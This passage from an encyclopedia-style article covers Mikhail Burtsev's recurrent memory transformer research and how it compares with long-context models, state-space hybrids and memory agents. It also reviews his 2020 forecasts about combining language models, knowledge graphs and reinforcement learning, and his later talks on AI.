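ARMT's most visible competitors are commercial models with very long context windows. They don't need special training for each task, but they lose accuracy as texts get longer. On *CorpusQA* (2026), which asks questions about whole collections of documents, GPT-5 scored 82.02 out of 100 at 128,000 tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.19. At a million tokens, Gemini dropped to 50.73 but was still far ahead of the other models tested.

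*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) later tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on finding a sorted sequence in a long list of words. Almost-sorted decoys did little harm near the target, but accuracy collapsed when they were scattered across the list. This fits BABILong's finding that distributed information is the hard part. Newer models have since replaced all of these models, and no comparable BABILong scores have been published for the leading models of December 2026.

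Another group of rivals, mainly state-space models such as Mamba and linear-attention models such as Gated DeltaNet, updates a fixed-size state at every token. Their updates are simple enough to process many tokens at once in training, which avoids much of RMT's trouble with long chains of steps. Like RMT, they can't look up the exact text again, so developers often build hybrids that include some layers of ordinary attention.

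Hybrids do not always beat transformers on BABILong. *M²RNN* (2026) compares models with seven billion weights. Its own hybrid scored 2.5 points above a plain transformer, but a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet scored 1.4 points below it. Researchers have also added memory to existing models, as Kuzmin and colleagues did with ARMT. *Titan-Llama* (2026) puts a small memory network into the first four layers of Llama-3.2-1B and keeps full attention in the rest. It was trained on sequences of at most 16,000 tokens but predicted text well at lengths up to 128,000, where Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet lost more accuracy.

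The third alternative leaves the neural network unchanged. An agent, a language model that uses tools to work through a task, can read a long text in parts, write notes to a file and consult them later. Its notes can grow without limit, people can check them, and the agent can reopen the original text if it missed something. None of this is possible with RMT. However, the agent has to decide what to note, and the reading and writing take time. *CorpusQA* relied on memory agents and retrieval for collections of four and ten million tokens, which were too long for the models themselves.

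### What independent researchers found

The most direct outside test of ARMT is in *Language Models Need Sleep*, by Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) at Google Research and Cornell. They compared it on BABILong with their own design, Hope, in which different parts of the network update at different rates as it reads. ARMT matched Hope up to about a million tokens and then degraded sharply, while Hope still worked at 10 million. The developers of a rival model ran this comparison, and Rodkin and colleagues had reported better results for ARMT at that length. Still, the result suggests that the 50-million-token record depends on the kind of question and the details of training.

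Other work questions how RMT and ARMT divide a text. In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025), a model that passed information on after each sentence reached a perplexity of 23.2. Versions that did so after a fixed number of tokens did worse, scoring between 24.2 and 24.7. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) reports that passing memory only between chunks works less well than giving every token access to recurrent memory. *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026) also objects to the fixed size of RMT's memory.

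Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, offers an explanation for why such models have done well at looking things up but have not spread to general language work. Predicting the next word usually requires only a few earlier words, so training does little to make a model store the rest. Badger trained a second network to reconstruct passages of 512 tokens from the final vector of an ordinary transformer. This second network recovered 5% of the tokens, barely more than from an untrained model. It recovered about a third from a transformer trained specifically to reproduce its input, and 77% from a different kind of network trained the same way. Badger did not test RMT's memory tokens, but the result agrees with the earlier finding that a single vector can hold over a thousand tokens when forced to.

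If training is the problem, the method in *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* might fix it. It first trains a transformer to produce useful memories, then trains a recurrent network to imitate them one step at a time, so the error signal doesn't have to travel back through the whole text. The method beat backpropagation through time on all five artificial tasks in the study, but it did not fully solve the task of linking keys to values, which ARMT's matrix is designed to do.

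No leading model is publicly known to use RMT or ARMT, but the companies that make the strongest closed models publish few details of their designs, so some could be using them. Tan and colleagues surveyed open models' designs up to September 2026 and found that hybrids had become more common, but that high-performing models still keep a way to look up individual earlier tokens.

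## What Burtsev has said about the road to AGI

Burtsev's papers on memory deal with what a model can retain and how far it can reason. He has given his opinions on where AI as a whole is heading in a few interviews. The fullest is *Where the world of neural networks is heading*, from the autumn of 2020, a few months after OpenAI introduced GPT-3. The English text is a machine translation from Russian, so its exact wording isn't very reliable. The interview is about how machines might come to understand people well enough to help them, and Burtsev never uses the term AGI in it.

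### What Burtsev expected in 2020

When the interviewer asked whether deep learning was close to its limit, Burtsev said he saw no ceiling yet in language processing, though it was "almost impossible to predict anything here". He regarded GPT as "purely extensive" development, meaning the same thing on a larger scale, and thought there was still room for something new. He was less hopeful about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It had progressed from Atari games to AlphaGo, a Go program that combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, but he had seen no qualitative change in the roughly two years before the interview.

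Asked why deep learning worked so well, Burtsev said it was hard to tell. A network with about as many adjustable weights as training examples ought to memorise the examples and fail on new ones, yet large networks often do well on new data. He offered an intuition from the work of Ivan Skorokhodov, a researcher in his laboratory. Every setting of a network's weights produces some error, and Skorokhodov showed that one can find a flat slice through the space of all settings on which the errors, plotted as heights, form almost any picture. Burtsev took this to mean that a network has enough freedom to learn its task even under absurd restrictions. That may explain why training finds a solution, but not why the solution works on new data.

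Burtsev also discussed experiments like the Turing test, in which people must judge whether they are talking to a machine. He thought the difference between a machine and a person was still significant in live conversation, though shrinking every year, and harder to notice in short posts. Someone had given a GPT model a Twitter account, and it gained many followers who didn't know a machine was writing the posts. Burtsev remarked that general, profound-sounding phrases suited a neural network well. His laboratory, DeepPavlov, described human-like comprehension of texts as the "Holy Grail" of the field and wrote that researchers were still far from it.

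When the interviewer asked where to expect a leap, Burtsev laughed and said he could answer that it would come from uniting all his favourite subjects. He then proposed several additions to give GPT the purpose and connection to the world that he thought it lacked.

One was the link to Wikidata, a knowledge graph that stores facts as connections between entries. A program looking for the mayor of the French capital can go from France to Paris and from Paris to its mayor. GPT had learned many such connections from its training text, but only implicitly. Burtsev thought that if it could use the graph, it would have a logical view of the world as well as fluency.

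He also wanted a model of human goals to steer the language model. Developers could train the whole system to help people achieve their goals. Someone who asks about trains to Leeds may need to be at a funeral by noon, and a useful assistant would have to work this out, check the situation and plan what to do. Burtsev thought reinforcement learning worked best for the planning, despite his doubts about its recent progress. He said it was an open question how to combine and optimise all these parts.

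His last suggestion was to use evolutionary methods to search for better network designs, which recalls his early simulations. He didn't expect quick results, because there were too many possible designs to search.

Burtsev hoped that better hardware would make it possible to combine language models, knowledge graphs and reinforcement learning in five to ten years. This would be "a quantum leap in the machine's understanding of man". People could then use the resulting assistant to help analyse images, medical records or the economic situation, or to choose goods. He did not list memory among the routes.

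The laboratory's software probably influenced this picture of an assistant made of separate parts. DeepPavlov's *It all started with a dream* introduces DREAM, an assistant based on the group's Alexa Prize chatbot. It had about 40 conversational skills and 14 annotators, programs that label the user's message before a skill responds. In the interview, Burtsev placed a system for switching between skills at the top of the laboratory's stack of tools.

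### The forecast six years later

Burtsev's forecast of five to ten years from the interview covers late 2025 to late 2030, so that period has not yet ended. He was right to give reinforcement learning a central place, though the stall he perceived did not last. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, basing the reward on people's rankings of the model's answers. From 2024, developers also rewarded models for reaching correct answers in mathematics and programming.

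If a model writes four answers to a problem and only one is correct, the correct answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.25. In a common version of the method, training then makes the correct answer more likely, with a strength of 0.75 (its reward minus the average), and each wrong answer less likely, with a strength of 0.25. Over many problems, the model learns to work at length before it answers, because that earns more reward. In the cellular-automaton experiments that Burtsev co-authored, this kind of training extended a small transformer's predictions from one step ahead to three.

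Developers now train agents in much the same way. The agent runs a search or a program, reads the result and decides what to do next, and the reward depends on whether it completes the task. This is close to the planning that Burtsev had in mind. Unlike AlphaGo, a language model mostly plans by writing out its reasoning, without a separate program that searches through possible moves.

The model of human goals took a different form. When developers train a language model on people's rankings of answers, they often build a second network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. This reward model represents what people want only on average, and developers normally use it during training, not to steer the finished assistant. In conversation, the same language model has to infer the user's purpose, plan and write the reply. Burtsev had expected a system of cooperating parts, but much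 of that division of labour turned out to be unnecessary.

Knowledge graphs have played a much smaller part than he expected. Leading assistants get most of their facts from their training text and from searching documents or the web. They can query Wikidata as one tool among many, as he wanted GPT to be able to do, but this was not the source of the leap. A graph stores a fact exactly, and an editor can correct it by changing one link. However, it contains only what someone has entered, in a form that suits capitals and birth dates better than arguments, instructions or a customer's complaint. Once models could read ordinary documents well, there was less need to convert those documents into a graph first. Some systems now use language models to build graphs. Microsoft's GraphRAG, released in 2024, builds a graph from a collection of documents and then uses that graph to answer questions.

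Like Burtsev, the Russian AI developer Anton Kolonin expected more from graphs. In a 2021 review for the Russian International Affairs Council, he wrote that Russia might achieve a breakthrough in neuro-symbolic systems. In one such design, neural networks process sights and sounds while a logical system makes the decisions. Kolonin thought the field was roughly where deep learning had been 10 to 15 years earlier. He wanted such systems mainly so that people could inspect their knowledge before relying on them, whereas Burtsev wanted to connect language to the world and to a purpose. The success of large language models has weakened Burtsev's reason more than Kolonin's, because a fluent and knowledgeable model can still be hard to inspect.

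Russian companies have also turned to agents. At the St Petersburg economic forum in June 2026, Sber (formerly Sberbank) presented a "self-evolving" agent together with scientists from AIRI and other organisations. According to www1.ru's *AI taught to self-evolve* (2026), Sber said the agent could improve its performance without constant manual adjustment. Burtsev had moved to London by then, and nothing connects him with the project. The AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin* reports that Sber had also issued a loan to a corporate client at the end of 2025 without any employee taking part. Both accounts come from the bank itself, but they show how ordinary the idea of a goal-directed assistant has become.

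Burtsev named no test for the promised leap in understanding people, so whether it has already happened depends on what counts as understanding. He did mention conversation that people can't tell from a human's, and by that standard machines have improved enormously since 2020. It is harder to say how well an assistant grasps what a particular person is trying to achieve, the ability he cared about most.

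### The 2021 book on strong AI

A year after the interview, Burtsev was one of several authors on a Russian book about AGI. Smolin and Shen's *How and why to overcome the barriers between us and AGI* gives the book's title in English as *Strong Artificial Intelligence: On the Approaches to Superintelligence*. The Russian word translated as "approaches" refers to the ground just outside a place, as in the approaches to a city, not to methods. The title therefore suggests that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is getting near. But publishers often have a say in titles, so this one is poor evidence of what any single author believed.

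Burtsev wrote the 232-page book with co-authors including O. L. Bukhvalov and A. A. Vedyakhin. His name comes first, but the first three names are in Russian alphabetical order, so this doesn't make him the lead author. The group's views on how to define strong AI, how to build it and how dangerous it might be can't simply be credited to him either.

Smolin and Shen cite the book for one statement, that AGI has gone from science fiction to a practical goal since about 2017. The statement describes what researchers are trying to do and implies no date for success. Smolin and Shen also argue that AGI is feasible and necessary, and that it could either speed up progress or deepen inequality, but these conclusions are their own, not the book's.

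D. I. Dubrovsky (2021), a philosopher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, credited Sberbank with a leading role in organising research on general AI. He defined general AI as a system that approaches the functional capabilities of natural intelligence, a looser standard than matching the whole range of human abilities. The Vedyakhin on the book's author list is almost certainly Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board. In 2026 he told the AI Alliance, an association of Russian companies, that current models cannot set their own goals. He said the task was "not a race for AGI" but practical AI with "controlled autonomy", because the consequences of mistakes in healthcare or complex production are too serious.

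Vedyakhin and Burtsev were asking for different things, although Vedyakhin's point sounds like Burtsev's old complaint that GPT had no purpose. In 2020 Burtsev wanted a model that understood a person's goals and helped to achieve them. In the interview, he did not propose a model that set its own goals, which would be a different kind of system with different risks.

### Talks on thinking, ethics and safety

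While he was at AIRI, Burtsev also gave a long Russian podcast interview. The host's notes, *Таймкоды и материалы к подкасту “Тренды в AI, NLP и проект DeepPavlop”* (roughly, timecodes and materials for a podcast on trends in AI and the DeepPavlov project), list the topics and when each began. Burtsev and the host spent a little over two minutes on whether language models think, nearly 14 on the ethical problems of large models, about 12 on what dialogue systems lack, and three and a half on how AI would change employment. They spent less than two minutes on hybrid AI, the centre of his 2020 forecast. The notes don't include his answers, so they show only that he was willing to discuss these topics.

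In the 2020 interview, Burtsev said he expected a huge shortage of staff in AI and encouraged listeners to join the field. He made no other remarks about jobs, including which ones AI might replace.

In 2023 he gave an interview to an AI meetup in Auckland, New Zealand. The topics included AGI, the Turing test and AI safety, but the announcement, *Prompting LLM's with 1M words with Dr Mikhail Burtsev*, reports only one of his opinions, that recurrent memory would show its full potential in harder applications than chatting with a language model. The organisers themselves promised insights from whole series of books without the loss of fidelity that comes from looking things up in a database or splitting a text into chunks. That oversells RMT, which also splits the text into segments and keeps only a compressed memory of them.

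Burtsev is not known to have predicted a date for AGI. The five to ten years he mentioned applied to a combination of techniques and a better understanding of people, and he said only that hardware would "perhaps" allow this. He has made no known statement on whether advanced AI could endanger humanity or how governments should regulate it. He discussed ethics at length in the podcast, so the lack of such statements does not imply indifference, but it also does not show whether he is worried.

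The boldest claim about Burtsev's work and superhuman AI came from the journalist Smith. The 2023 Sifted article ended with Smith noting that people often cited limited memory as a reason not to expect superhuman AI soon, and suggesting that the new research "may have radically shortened that horizon". Burtsev expressed a narrower hope in the article. Developers cut long training texts into chunks, so a model can't learn how something in one chunk depends on something in another. He thought recurrent memory would let them train on much longer sequences and so improve generative models. Smith's conclusion also assumes that memory was the main obstacle and that RMT had removed it. The second assumption was already doubtful in 2023, since the two-million-token test required RMT to retain only one or two short facts.

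Burtsev has continued to speak publicly about the narrower problem. LIMS's *Frontiers of AI* (2026) announced two talks for invited guests on 18 May 2026. His half-hour talk, "Breaking the context barrier", was about models that read a continuous stream of text, logs or measurements while updating a trainable memory. The other talk, by the mathematician Yang-Hui He, was about wider questions of machine intelligence and the nature of knowledge.
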